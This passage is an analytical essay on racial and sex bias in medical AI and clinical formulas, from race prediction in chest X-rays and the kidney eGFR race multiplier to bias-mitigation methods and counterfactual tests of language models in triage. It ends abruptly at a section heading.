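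Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that technical settings for taking and processing the images also affected race prediction. Correcting for differences in these settings, without using anyone's race, reduced the gap in under-diagnosis. *RadDiff* (2026) also attributes race prediction largely to non-biological causes. The settings probably don't fully explain race prediction, because the networks in the 2022 study still predicted race well when trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital.

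The experiments above tested what a network can learn when someone trains it to find race, not whether a diagnostic model uses race. Gichoya and colleagues went beyond those experiments when they wrote that models appear to use it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested whether models use race on 230,697 X-rays from Boston. They used general-purpose image models whose internal representation of each X-ray distinguished Black from white patients with a score of 83% and men from women with a score of 94%. When they subtracted the part of the representation that predicted race and retrained the disease classifier on what remained, its score fell by only 0.15 percentage points. Subtracting sex lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, while subtracting heart failure, which the models distinguished less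 well than race, lowered it by 1.8 points.

Racial groups still differed by about 7 points in how well the models ranked patients, and those gaps varied with how common each finding was in each group. So a developer could remove most of the race signal without narrowing the gap. However, the method removes only simple, linear traces of race, and a more flexible program could still predict race from what remained with a score of 91%.

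Cropping X-rays is a simpler way to try to hide race. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cropped them to a box around the lungs. On images from another hospital, the score for reading race from a diagnostic model fell from 62% to 59%, with almost no loss in diagnostic performance. On images from the original hospital, race was as readable as before. They call the method effective, but that seems to overstate a change of three points.

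### The kidney equation

The clearest example of deliberately using race as an input comes from kidney medicine. Doctors judge kidney function by how much fluid the kidneys filter per minute. Measuring this directly is difficult, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly. They use an ordinary formula that predates modern AI, but choosing its inputs raises the same problem.

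The first widely used equation for estimating kidney function, from 1999, raised the estimate for every Black patient by 21%. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, trace this increase to the claim that Black people have more muscle on average, which they call a misconception. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), some of the supporting studies included few Black patients. The increase was 16% in a 2009 successor and 8% in a 2012 version that added a second blood marker, cystatin C. This suggests that the adjustment for race can be smaller when the direct measurements are better.

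The multiplier did most harm at the threshold for transplant waiting time. An American patient who isn't yet on dialysis can start to build up waiting time once the estimate falls to 20. If a Black patient's estimate would be 18 without the multiplier, the 2009 equation gives 18 × 1.16 = 20.9, so waiting time doesn't start. It starts only when the unadjusted estimate reaches 20 / 1.16 = 17.2. For someone losing 2 points a year, the further drop from 20 to 17.2 delays the start by 1.4 years.

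In 2021 a joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation without race. Obayemi and colleagues describe a dispute over accuracy in which some saw the change as an unscientific concession to campaigners, while others thought it was unscientific to use a yes-or-no race variable at all. The national transplant network required the new equation from July 2022. This did not restore lost waiting time to Black patients who had already joined the list late, so from January 2023 the network gave transplant centres a year to search old records, work out when each Black candidate would have qualified under the new equation, and apply for the lost time to be credited.

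Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published a national study of the effect in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. HealthDay (2026) reports that 31% of the transplant candidates in the study were Black, and that 21,119 candidates had received credit by June 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that fewer than one in three Black candidates received any. The median credit was 1.7 years and the mean was 2.4 years (51,061 years in total), so some candidates must have gained far more than the median. The researchers compared the trend in transplant rates before and after the policy began. Among Black candidates, the rate jumped by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings, then declined slowly, at the same pace as everyone else's.

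Kidneys are scarce, so moving one person up the queue moves others down. If every additional kidney for Black candidates had come from the other candidates, the others' transplant rate would have fallen by about 2.4 per 1,000. The study instead estimated a rise of 0.6 per 1,000, which could easily be chance. Transplants were increasing overall in those years, which probably reduced any harm to other candidates. The study was not randomised, but a general improvement in transplant care is unlikely to explain a jump that occurred only among Black candidates.

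Credit also depended on old test results. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues found that 109 of 274 listed Black candidates got back between one month and 21 years of waiting time. For another 104, the centre could find no suitable old blood test. The rest had already received a transplant, left the list or died. *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List* (Glasgow, 2026) describes a national analysis in which the share of candidates credited varied between centres. Its lead researcher, Jesse Schold, suggests that patients with better access to care probably had more old results to draw on. If so, the remedy was less likely to help patients with poorer access to care.

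Elsewhere in kidney care, the new equation seems to have changed little. Stanford Health Policy's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care* describes a study of more than 547,000 adults at Stanford's health system, which switched to the new equation in December 2021. Nearly two years later, referrals and visits to kidney specialists had not changed for Black patients or anyone else. The NYC Health Department's *NYC Coalition to End Racism in Clinical Algorithms (CERCA) Program Evaluation* (2025) cites a 2021 projection of a much larger effect, in which removing race would qualify 300,000 more Black Americans for referral to a specialist.

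The difference is plausible because the two decisions use the number differently. The transplant list applies a fixed rule to the number, so changing it changes a patient's place. A family doctor weighs the number with many other factors, and a patient who newly qualifies for a referral may still lack insurance or time off work. Stanford is also a single, well-resourced system, and results might differ elsewhere.

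### Lung function

A lung test measures how much air a person can blow out, and software compares the result with a predicted normal value for someone of the same age, sex and height. American machines also adjusted for race, on the assumption that Black patients' lungs are 10% to 15% smaller than white patients' and Asian patients' lungs are 4% to 6% smaller. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended using the same reference for all races.

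Suppose the old reference predicts 4.0 litres for a white man and 3.4 litres for a Black man of the same age and height, while the new one predicts 3.7 litres for both. Suppose also that a clinic treats anything below 80% of the prediction as impaired.

| | Measured | Old reference | New reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patient | 2.9 litres | 85%, normal | 78%, impaired |
| White patient | 3.1 litres | 78%, impaired | 84%, normal |

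The Black patient gains a diagnosis and perhaps treatment or disability benefits, and the white patient may lose them. But doctors also use lung tests to decide whether someone can safely have surgery or do a demanding job, so the Black patient may be denied these and the white patient may be cleared for them. The NYC Health Department, which campaigns against race adjustment, cites an estimate that dropping it could identify lung problems in another million Black people. That estimate doesn't count the people who would lose a diagnosis, an operation or a job.

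The average in each group is also not enough to determine which reference is right. If polluted air or childhood poverty has damaged many people's lungs in one group, that group's average will be low, and a reference based on it will classify the damage as normal.

### The case for keeping race

Removing race can also hurt the patients it is meant to protect. Khor and colleagues (2023) found that leaving race and ethnicity out of models that predict colorectal cancer recurrence worsened calibration and increased missed recurrences in minority groups. Differences in care, not only biology, can cause this. If one group gets slower follow-up care, its members may have more recurrences than their recorded tumour details would suggest. A model without race will then understate their risk in the same way as the model given only the oximeter reading.

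Race adjustment doesn't always work against Black patients. *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, published by the health policy research organisation KFF, describes a heart-risk calculator that assigned Black patients a higher risk than otherwise similar patients, which made doctors more likely to offer them statins. KFF listed this as possible over-prescription, but someone who thinks doctors under-treat Black patients might welcome it.

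Even the new kidney equation involves a compromise. If average kidney function differs between Black patients and other patients of the same age, sex and creatinine level, a single equation fitted to everyone will slightly underestimate it for one group and slightly overestimate it for the other. An underestimate brings earlier access to the transplant list, but it can also lead a doctor to prescribe too small a dose of a drug that the kidneys clear.

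The most accurate equation can also differ from the one that makes access most equal. UCSF's *For Black patients, nixing ‘race adjustment’ may improve kidney transplant odds* reports that the race-free equation using creatinine alone may do most to reduce racial differences in waiting time before dialysis. Differences remained under the race-free equation that also uses cystatin C. Elaine Ku, a researcher on that study, had earlier found that reintroducing race in Black patients' favour, by listing them at a slightly higher level of kidney function than white patients, might make access more equal.

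Advocates of removal have a reasonable answer to the argument from precision, which is to replace broad racial categories with the specific factors that matter for each patient, as the Digital Medicine Society recommends. For example, a calculator for the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean used to predict a lower chance for Black and Latina women. The NYC Health Department cites a survey in which about one in five nurse-midwives said the calculator was used to discourage or prevent women from trying a vaginal birth. In 2021 the calculator's developers dropped race and ethnicity and added a history of high blood pressure. In other cases, though, the factor that matters may be unrecorded or even unknown.

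The decision to include race or sex in a model should depend partly on how its score will be used. A higher predicted risk of recurrence can bring a patient extra scans, so leaving race out may mean that a recurrence goes undiagnosed. But if including race lowers a woman's predicted chance of a vaginal birth, she may lose that option altogether. Even if predictions that used race matched past outcomes, those outcomes partly reflected how hospitals had treated women of each race, and steering more women towards surgery on that basis would keep those differences in place.

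### Why sex is usually a different case

The task force that removed race from the kidney equation kept sex, and reference equations for lung function still use it. The usual defence is that sex has a more direct physical link to the measurement than race does. Men have more muscle on average and therefore produce more creatinine, so the same blood level indicates different kidney function in a man and a woman. Duffy and colleagues make a similar point about the heart, whose structure differs between the sexes in well-documented ways, while standard ultrasound measurements vary little by race.

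Some thresholds differ by sex for the same reason. Doctors commonly diagnose anaemia below 13 grams of haemoglobin per decilitre of blood in men and below 12 in women who aren't pregnant. If they used 13 for everyone, they would label many healthy women anaemic, and if they used 12, they would miss some anaemic men. By contrast, the NYC Health Department lists race-specific thresholds for anaemia in pregnancy as no longer recommended.

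A separate threshold can still miss illness. If many of the women whose blood set the normal range were short of iron without knowing it, the threshold for women is too low. A lung reference based on damaged lungs has the same fault. Recorded sex can also be misleading for an individual, such as a transgender man whose hormone treatment has increased his muscle mass. A developer therefore needs evidence that using sex improves decisions in the specific task. In the Boston X-ray study, removing sex made almost no difference to the detection of disease.

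Separate thresholds for racial groups are harder to defend on physical grounds, though the statistical motive is similar. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) examined 117 chest X-ray models and found that the differences arise at the shared decision threshold. A hospital could give each group its own threshold so that it misses the same share of disease in each. It would then treat two people with identical scores differently because of their recorded race, and would have to decide what to do with patients of mixed or unknown race. Lotter's correction for how staff took the image avoids both problems, as does better measurement when someone can identify what to measure.

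### Where practice stands

Medicine in the United States is moving away from using race as an input. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (November 2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions have dropped race-based tools. American hospitals also have a legal duty to identify such tools. In the Philadelphia area, twelve health systems agreed to stop adjusting four tools for race. *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms*, from AONL, an organisation of nursing leaders, reports that 721 patients there moved onto or up the kidney transplant list after the kidney function equation changed.

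Kidney function is the most settled case, but *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reported in October that health systems had taken up the 2021 equation unevenly. Many prescribers still set drug doses with the Cockcroft-Gault equation, which is nearly 50 years old. It has no race term, but its developers derived it using data from 249 white men. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations called for the 2021 equation to replace it.

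## Methods for reducing bias and what they cost

Taking race out of the kidney equation changed one input to a formula. Developers can also change the data a model learns from, the goal it is trained to meet, or the scores it produces. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation* (Zhang, Masroor and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods for reducing bias by whether they act before, during or after training. The timing matters to a hospital because a method that acts before or during training usually requires patients' groups only in the training records, while a correction that treats groups differently after training requires the group of every new patient.

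None of these methods corrects a badly chosen target variable. A model trained to predict the cost of care instead of illness will still predict cost afterwards, though with smaller gaps between groups.

### More examples, real or synthetic

If a group has too few examples in the data, the obvious remedy is to collect more, though this doesn't help if the measuring instrument is at fault. Further training on a more varied set of photographs closed the performance gap between light and dark skin in the cancer programs that Daneshjou and colleagues tested. The hospital needs no extra information about its patients to use the improved model. Most of the expense is in recruiting people and labelling their images. *The MAMA-MIA Challenge* (Garrucho, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a breast-scan competition that used scans of 1,506 American patients. For these scans, 16 clinicians from 10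 institutions checked the tumour outlines and corrected them by hand where needed.

When real images are scarce, developers can generate synthetic ones. In *FairGen*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for skin photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans. They used a diffusion model, which generates images after being trained to remove random noise from real ones. They trained it on rare combinations of group and disease more often than these occur in the data, and rewarded it for variety across groups and for features that doctors look for. Psoriasis, for example, tends to look salmon pink on light skin but greyish or violet on dark skin. They then trained diagnostic models on a mixture of synthetic and real images.

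Li and colleagues report fairness improvements of 95.9% for skin, 80.0% for chest X-rays and 35.2% for brain scans, with accuracy competitive with that of models trained on real images alone. Those percentages are hard to interpret. They cover four fairness measures, including equal flag rates, which a model can improve by diagnosing a disease equally often in two groups even if the disease is more common in one. They also don't show how many more cancers a model would catch on dark skin. The team also reweighted the data when training the diagnostic models, so the synthetic images may not account for all of the improvement.

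In a blinded test, experts saw a real and a synthetic image of a disease and chose the one that better showed its features. They preferred the synthetic image in 85% of the skin comparisons, 55% of the chest comparisons and 25% of the brain comparisons. The low figure for brain scans suggests that the generator often lost the subtle signs of dementia. The high figure for skin may also point to a problem, because a model trained on images that show the disease more clearly than real patients do could learn to recognise textbook cases and miss atypical ones. A generator whose training data include only 50 lesions on dark skin can produce any number of variations on them, but it has no information about forms of the disease that those 50 patients didn't have.

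### Reweighing the training records

Reweighing, which Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders described in 2012, changes how much each training record counts without altering the records themselves. It suits records in which past decisions favoured one group. Amsterdam used a method of this type on a model for screening welfare applications.

Suppose the target is whether a doctor referred a patient to a specialist, and a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, half in group A and half in group B. Doctors referred 200 patients in group A and only 100 equally ill patients in group B. Each record gets the weight

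w = P(group) × P(target) / P(group, target).

The numerator is the share of all records that would have this group and this outcome if group and outcome were unrelated. The denominator is the share that actually have both. For a referred patient in group A, the weight is 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.2 = 0.75.

| | Patients | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, referred | 200 | 0.75 | 150 |
| Group A, not referred | 300 | 1.17 | 350 |
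| Group B, referred | 100 | 1.50 | 150 |
| Group B, not referred | 400 | 0.875 | 350 |

The weighted referral rate is now 30% in both groups, so a model trained on the weighted records is less likely to treat membership of group B, or anything correlated with it, as a sign that a patient needs no referral. Once trained, the model can be used without data on patients' group membership.

The formula gives the same weights whether a difference between groups is unfair or real. If 40% of group A and 20% of group B really had a disease, a model trained with those weights to predict it would underestimate the risk in group A and overestimate it in group B.

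Reweighing also does little for a group that is too small. The formula never changes a group's share of the data, so each group's weighted total in the table is still 500. Where a combination of group and outcome is rare, its few records can get very large weights. At a weight of 20, one wrongly labelled patient affects the model as much as 20 would at a weight of 1. Copying scarce records has a similar weakness, because the same few cases could be reused many times. Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, about a study of 109,490 patients in which 86% of the data came from white patients.

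### A penalty on gaps during training

Ordinary training tries to minimise the average error. A developer can add a penalty, so that training minimises

average error + λ × gap between groups,

where λ is a number that sets how much the gap matters. Take the two rules for classifying skin lesions from earlier. Rule A misclassifies 4% of lesions on light skin and 40% on dark skin, while rule B misclassifies 8% and 10%. With 950 photographs of light skin and 50 of dark skin, the average errors are 5.8% and 8.1%, so ordinary training picks rule A. The gaps are 36 points and 2 points. If λ is 0.1, rule A scores 5.8 + 3.6 = 9.4 and rule B scores 8.1 + 0.2 = 8.3, so training picks rule B.

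Penalizing the gap in error rates between groups addresses a model's neglect of a group that contributes little to the average, but it can also produce a terrible model. A rule C that misclassifies 41% of lesions on both light and dark skin has a gap of zero. With λ at 20, rule B scores 48.1 and rule C scores 41. Training picks rule C because its score is lower, even though it is worse than rule B for both groups.

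Some penalties discourage a model from encoding a patient's group. In adversarial training, a second network is trained to predict each patient's group from the first network's internal representation, and the first network is penalised when the prediction is correct. Zhang and colleagues warn that this often reduces accuracy. One likely reason is that some information about the group, such as signs of age in an X-ray, also helps to detect disease.

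*MultiFair* (Zubair, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) penalises gaps between groups in AUC, the standard measure of how well a model ranks ill patients above well ones. The method is for models that combine several kinds of data, such as eye scans and clinical notes, since one kind may work better for some groups than for others. Groups with equal AUC can still have different error rates at a shared threshold, as the chest X-ray studies showed.

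### Training for the worst-served group

Another approach aims to minimise the highest group error, regardless of the gap between groups. The best-known version is GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation). In each round of training, the algorithm calculates the average error in every group, gives more weight to groups with high errors, and adjusts the model to reduce the weighted total. Over many rounds, the weight shifts towards whichever group has the highest error.

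Of the three skin rules, GroupDRO would select rule B, because its worst-group error is 10%, compared with 40% for rule A and 41% for rule C. It would never select rule C, however strongly the developer cared about the gap between groups. But it might select a rule D that misclassifies 9.9% of lesions in both groups. On the 1,000 photographs, rule D makes 99 errors and rule B makes 81, so about 18 more people with light skin get a wrong answer while those with dark skin gain almost nothing. GroupDRO can also give a group extra weight in training without reducing its errors, if those errors come from blurred images or wrong labels.

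Kurian and colleagues combined a penalty with a search for the worst-served group. Their method works on small batches of 64 images:

1. Among the ill patients in the batch, it finds the group with the lowest average predicted probability of disease, which is the group most at risk of missed illness.
2. Among the well patients, it finds the group with the highest average predicted probability, which is the group most at risk of false alarms.
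3. It adds a penalty if the lowest-scoring ill patients in the first of these groups score below the highest-scoring well patients in the whole batch, and a matching penalty for false alarms.

The search covers age, race and sex together, so the worst-served group might be women in one batch and patients over 60 in the next. The developer needs to know these characteristics for the patients in the training images, and needs enough ill and well patients from each group to compare the groups meaningfully. The hospital does not need this information to use the finished model, which takes only the image as input.

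### Recalibrating the scores by group

Recalibration corrects the probabilities of a finished model. Suppose a calculator puts some people's risk of heart disease at 10%, and 10% of the men but 15% of the women among them develop it. The hospital can replace 10% with 15% for the women and correct their other scores in the same way. If doctors treat people with a risk above 12%, women who used to score 10% now get treatment. The women's ranking relative to one another stays the same, so recalibration has the same effect on who gets treated as lowering the threshold for women on the old scores.

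This works when scores are too high or too low for a group, whatever the reason, provided the outcomes in the records are correct. It can't help a model tell ill women from well women. As the impossibility results showed, it also doesn't produce equal error rates when base rates differ between groups.

Correcting risk scores for women as a whole may still leave the scores wrong for older women from immigrant families. An algorithm can check many overlapping groups, correct the scores of the groups with the largest errors, and repeat until the remaining errors are small. Tseng and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Barda and colleagues that recalibrated established risk calculators for heart disease and bone fractures, using data from more than a million people for each. The groups combined age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history, and each had at least 5,000 members.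 The method needs large groups because, if 1% of people develop the disease, a group of 500 supplies only about five cases from which to estimate a correction. Barda and colleagues tested the result on people whose data the algorithm had not used, but only within the same Israeli health insurer.

### Separate thresholds and a coin toss

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, showed how to give any finished model equal error rates without retraining it. Their method needs a table of scores, outcomes and groups to set the rule, and then each new patient's score and group. Suppose a screening tool ranks patients better in group A than in group B:

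| Group | Threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 75% | 5% |
| A | 50 | 80% | 8% |
| A | 20 | 95% | 45% |
| B | 40 | 80% | 15% |

Using a different threshold for each group can equalize sensitivity. With a threshold of 50 in group A and 40 in group B, the system detects 80% of ill people in each group, but the false positive rates still differ, at 8% in group A and 15% in group B. Lowering group A's threshold until its false positive rate reached 15% would raise its sensitivity above 80%, so no threshold for group A matches both of group B's rates.

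Hardt and colleagues solve this by applying the threshold of 60 to a random three quarters of the patients in group A and the threshold of 20 to the rest. The sensitivity becomes 0.75 × 75% + 0.25 × 95% = 80%, and the false positive rate becomes 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 45% = 15%. The tool therefore flags everyone in group A above 60, nobody below 20, and a random quarter of those in between.

The error rates now match exactly, but neither group benefits. If group A has 200 ill and 800 well people, the tool still detects 160 of the ill, but false alarms rise from 64 to 120. Nothing changes in group B. Two patients in group A with a score of 55 may also get different decisions by chance, and a patient with a score of 25 may get a follow-up test that one with a score of 55 doesn't. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) notes that such objections have discouraged the use of randomisation,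 and reports better results from collecting more information about the people being assessed.

Hardt and colleagues recommend investing in better data first and using their method only when that is no longer possible. They also argue that requiring equal error rates gives organisations a reason to invest, because a lender that has to classify everyone as poorly as the group it predicts least accurately loses money until it learns to predict that group better.

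"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to calculate how much of the maximum profit a lender would keep under different rules. The lender would keep 99.3% with one threshold for all races, 92.8% when approving the same share of reliable borrowers in each racial group, 80.2% with equal error rates, and 69.8% with equal approval rates. Fairness therefore cost between 7% and 30% of profit, depending on the definition. Equal error rates also made it slightly harder for reliable borrowers of every race to get a loan.

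A hospital may not know, or may not want to record, each new patient's group. Zhang and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need this information. They train a separate predictor for each group and a "gate" that uses the image to set how much weight each predictor gets and whether to involve a clinician. They report better trade-offs than methods that handle fairness and human oversight separately. Since networks can often detect race and sex in medical images, the gate may partly be inferring the patient's group, so a hospital that objects on principle to using the group might also object to this method.

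### Levelling down

The coin toss is an example of levelling down, which closes a gap by making the tool worse for the better-served group and no better for the other. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that common fairness methods routinely do this. Their main example is an imaginary tool that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients.

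Suppose that 100 white patients and 100 Black patients will develop cancer, and the tool flags 80 of the white patients and 60 of the Black patients. The developer lowers the threshold for Black patients until the tool flags 70 of them, and stops there because going further would produce more false alarms than the clinic can accept. The developer can close the remaining 10-point gap by raising the threshold for white patients until the tool flags only 70 of them too. This second change makes sensitivity equal, but it causes the tool to miss 10 more white patients who will develop cancer and doesn't help any Black patients.

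Reducing bias can make a model worse for the better-served group without anyone intending it. A rule of equal sensitivity doesn't set the level of sensitivity, so developers usually choose the most accurate model that satisfies it. Changing the predictions the model is least sure about reduces accuracy the least. Accuracy therefore falls less when uncertain cases are changed in both groups than when the worse-served group's sensitivity is raised to match the other's by changing cases about which the model is more confident. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, including reweighing on a set of German credit records, and found that results worsened for the better-served group as they improved for the other. They also cite computer vision research in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap by reducing average sensitivity in every group.

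Developers may not notice that a method for reducing bias has lowered sensitivity, because they often report only the difference between groups. A gap that falls from 10 points to zero looks the same whether both groups end up with a sensitivity of 80% or 70%.

Mittelstadt and colleagues object to levelling down mainly because it harms patients without benefiting anyone. It can also stigmatise the group it is meant to help, and it misses a chance to improve care. Of the main theories of justice, only strict egalitarianism, which values equality even when it helps nobody, clearly supports it. They allow some exceptions. When a lawsuit tried to stop Benton County, Oregon, from extending marriage to same-sex couples, the county stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the dispute over the state's marriage law was resolved. A developer could likewise hold a model back to force improvements,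 but Mittelstadt and colleagues think fairness methods are seldom used for this purpose.

Hardt and colleagues' argument about incentives is the best reply, but it is more convincing for loans than for cancer. A lender that predicts badly for one group loses profit when it equalizes error rates. In the cancer example, patients are harmed instead, and the developer may lose nothing.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead. A hospital might require the tool to catch at least 70% of future cancers in every group. In the example, the first change of threshold meets that requirement, so there is no reason to change the threshold for white patients. They tested the idea on a public census dataset, requiring a minimum rate of favourable decisions. As they raised the minimum, the rate for the disadvantaged group rose until it matched the other group's, and then both rose together.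 Accuracy fell substantially at the highest minimums. The demonstration used the training data, so it shows how the method behaves but not how well it would work on new people.

A minimum rate must be paired with a limit on false alarms, because a tool that flags everybody meets any minimum for sensitivity. It also doesn't settle how to allocate limited places. If an extra-care programme can take only 100 patients, admitting more from one group means admitting fewer from another. Unlike levelling down, this transfers a benefit from one group to the other, and people can defend or oppose it on those terms.

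### Tests on medical images

Early researchers tested methods for reducing bias on different data with different measures, so their results were hard to compare. The MEDFAIR benchmark introduced standard tests across several types of medical image. Zhang and colleagues cite it for the finding that GroupDRO can protect the worst-served groups but reduce overall performance.

Kurian and colleagues ran a more recent comparison in 2026. They trained models to detect glaucoma on 3,300 eye scans and three common chest conditions on 82,282 X-rays. The gap score in the table is an average over age, race and sex, where 0 means equal error rates. The change in AUC is in percentage points.

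| Method | Eye scans: gap score | Eye scans: change in AUC | Chest X-rays: gap score | Chest X-rays: change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.354 | – | 0.254 | – |
| GroupDRO | 0.323 | −1.1 | 0.163 | −0.8 |
| Extra weight on misclassified images | 0.273 | −6.1 | 0.156 | −1.5 |
| Adversarial training | 0.290 | −0.8 | 0.154 | −1.0 |
| Kurian and colleagues' penalty | 0.226 | −0.6 | 0.127 | −0.7 |

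All the methods narrowed the gaps, and most lost little accuracy. The new penalty roughly halved the gap score on chest X-rays, but its lead over older methods is less certain. For race on chest X-rays, for example, its gap score was 0.174, compared with 0.203 for adversarial training, a difference well within the margin of error. The loss of accuracy from the same method can also vary between datasets. Giving extra weight to misclassified images reduced accuracy only a little on one dataset but much more on another.

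The gap score has a weakness of its own. For each characteristic, such as race, it is

1 − ½ × (lowest sensitivity / highest sensitivity + lowest false positive rate / highest false positive rate).

Suppose two groups have the same sensitivity, but their false positive rates are 5% and 10%, giving a score of 0.25. If both false positive rates rise by 20 percentage points, to 25% and 30%, the score improves to 0.08 even though both groups get far more false alarms. The small changes in AUC don't rule this out, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. A hospital would need to see each group's sensitivity and false positive rate before and after bias reduction.

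Kurian and colleagues tested their models on images from the same collections they had used for training, which is an easier test than using images from a new hospital. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), the first version of their study of chest X-ray models, Yang, Zhang and colleagues examined whether models use demographic information as a shortcut to a diagnosis, and how fairness changes when the shortcut stops working. They used six collections of X-rays and found that the models that looked fairest in Boston sometimes had larger fairness gaps elsewhere.

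Suppose the scanner at one hospital makes women's scores 5 points too low, and the developer makes the errors equal for women and men by lowering the threshold for women from 50 to 45. At a second hospital, where the scanner has no such fault, the same correction gives women too many false alarms. A penalty during training can go wrong in the same way, because it also removes the gaps found in one hospital's data.

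In a breast-scan competition run by Garrucho and colleagues, teams trained models on American patients to outline tumours and predict whether chemotherapy would eliminate the cancer before surgery. The organisers tested the models on 574 patients from hospitals in Spain, Poland and Lithuania, and scored them partly on how consistently they performed across age, menopausal status and breast density, but not race. Performance varied considerably among the 21 teams in the final phase, and the most accurate models were not always the most consistent.

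Even less evidence comes from real clinics. Tseng and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of mitigation methods in health care published between 2018 and 2024. They rated 11 as preliminary technical evidence and five as validated on clinical data, and none had tested a method in live care. Some of the studies did not address differences between demographic groups. One corrected an imbalance between healthy people and people with colorectal cancer, which raised sensitivity from 85% to 93%, but this gain does not show whether the model treats men and women alike.

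### Whether fairness has to cost accuracy

Developers can sometimes make a model fairer without making it less accurate. They would have to give up some accuracy if they started with the most accurate possible model for a fixed dataset and target, and that model did not meet the fairness requirement. But real models are rarely the best possible, and more data can often improve them, as with the dermatology programs. Legal scholars and computer scientists led by Emily Black also point out that a prediction problem almost always has several equally accurate models, some of which treat groups more equally than others.

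In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) question the target that models are trained to predict. They trained models on the COMPAS data and required equal rates of high-risk predictions across racial groups. Accuracy in predicting the recorded risk category fell by 31% for Black defendants and by 5% for other defendants. When they checked the predictions against a two-year follow-up of reoffending, total errors rose from 321 to 424.

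Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that some of those errors are only apparent, because the records count arrests, and the police arrest offenders from some groups at higher rates than others. They cite estimates that Black people make up 12.5% of illegal drug users in the United States and 29% of drug arrests. A model that predicts arrests less well may therefore predict offending just as well, or even better.

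Bias in arrest data is a good reason to distrust the measured loss of accuracy, but it doesn't show that the real loss is zero. Showing that would require knowing who had offended without being arrested, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that no reliable data on this exist. The bias also probably differs by crime. It may be large for drug possession and smaller for murder, so the same fairness requirement could cause almost no real loss of accuracy in one prediction and a substantial loss in another.

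In a study of mortgages by Zou and Khern-am-nuai, a fairness constraint reduced the difference in approval rates between Black applicants and others from 17.4 percentage points to 1.5. The model approved 12,494 Black applicants instead of 4,722, and also approved 6% more of the other applicants. Overall accuracy fell by about 3 points, but accuracy for Black applicants fell by almost 15. However, accuracy was measured against past lenders' decisions, and the study found that those lenders had been less likely to approve Black applicants even when other characteristics were similar. Some of the lost accuracy therefore comes from disagreeing with unfair refusals. The rest may come from approving loans that borrowers wouldn't repay, but records of approvals can't show how many of these there would be.

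## Bias in language models used for clinical decisions

Most methods for reducing bias assume a model with one target, a score and a threshold. General language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have none of these. Developers train them first to predict the next word in a large collection of text, and then to give useful answers. A doctor can ask the same model to decide how urgently a patient needs care, list possible diagnoses or write a letter, but the training data contain no set of labelled correct answers for any of these tasks.

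To compare how a language model performs for men and for women, an auditor has to pick a task, write a prompt, and turn the model's answers into something countable, because there is no ready-made sensitivity figure for each group to look up. The results apply to that task and prompt, and a different wording might change them. Answers also vary between runs because language models usually choose words partly at random. In *Coding Inequity*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, using several prompts for most experiments and running each one repeatedly.

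### Changing one word in a patient's record

A counterfactual test, which changes only the stated group, suits language models because it doesn't require a right answer. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, ran one on emergency triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. One of their cases begins "A 47-year-old male presents to the emergency department" and describes a fever two days after a medical procedure. The researchers put "White" or "Black" before "male" and changed nothing else. The prompt asked for a triage level from 1 (resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent), and for decisions on tests, scans, admission, painkillers and mental health referral. They counted how often the two versions got different levels, and which version got the more urgent one.

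The direction of the changes matters because a model can answer the same text differently by chance. If a model changes its answer in 8 of 100 cases when it reads identical text twice, then 8 changes in 100 after a swap of race are no evidence of bias. But chance should lead the model to rate the Black version as more urgent about as often as the White version, so a split of 99 to 11 among the changed answers would be strong evidence of bias.

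The test can miss a lot of bias. A record may hint at a patient's background without stating it. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) tested for this by varying 32 indirect details in emergency cases, and found that bias persisted. A model might also treat Black women differently from Black men and white women, so *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) examined sex and race in combination.

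A model can make the same mistake in both versions of a case and still pass a counterfactual test. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service OpenAI launched in January 2026, gave advice that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies it tested. If the service had done so equally for every group, a counterfactual test would not have detected the problem.

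### Thirty-two backgrounds for the same patient

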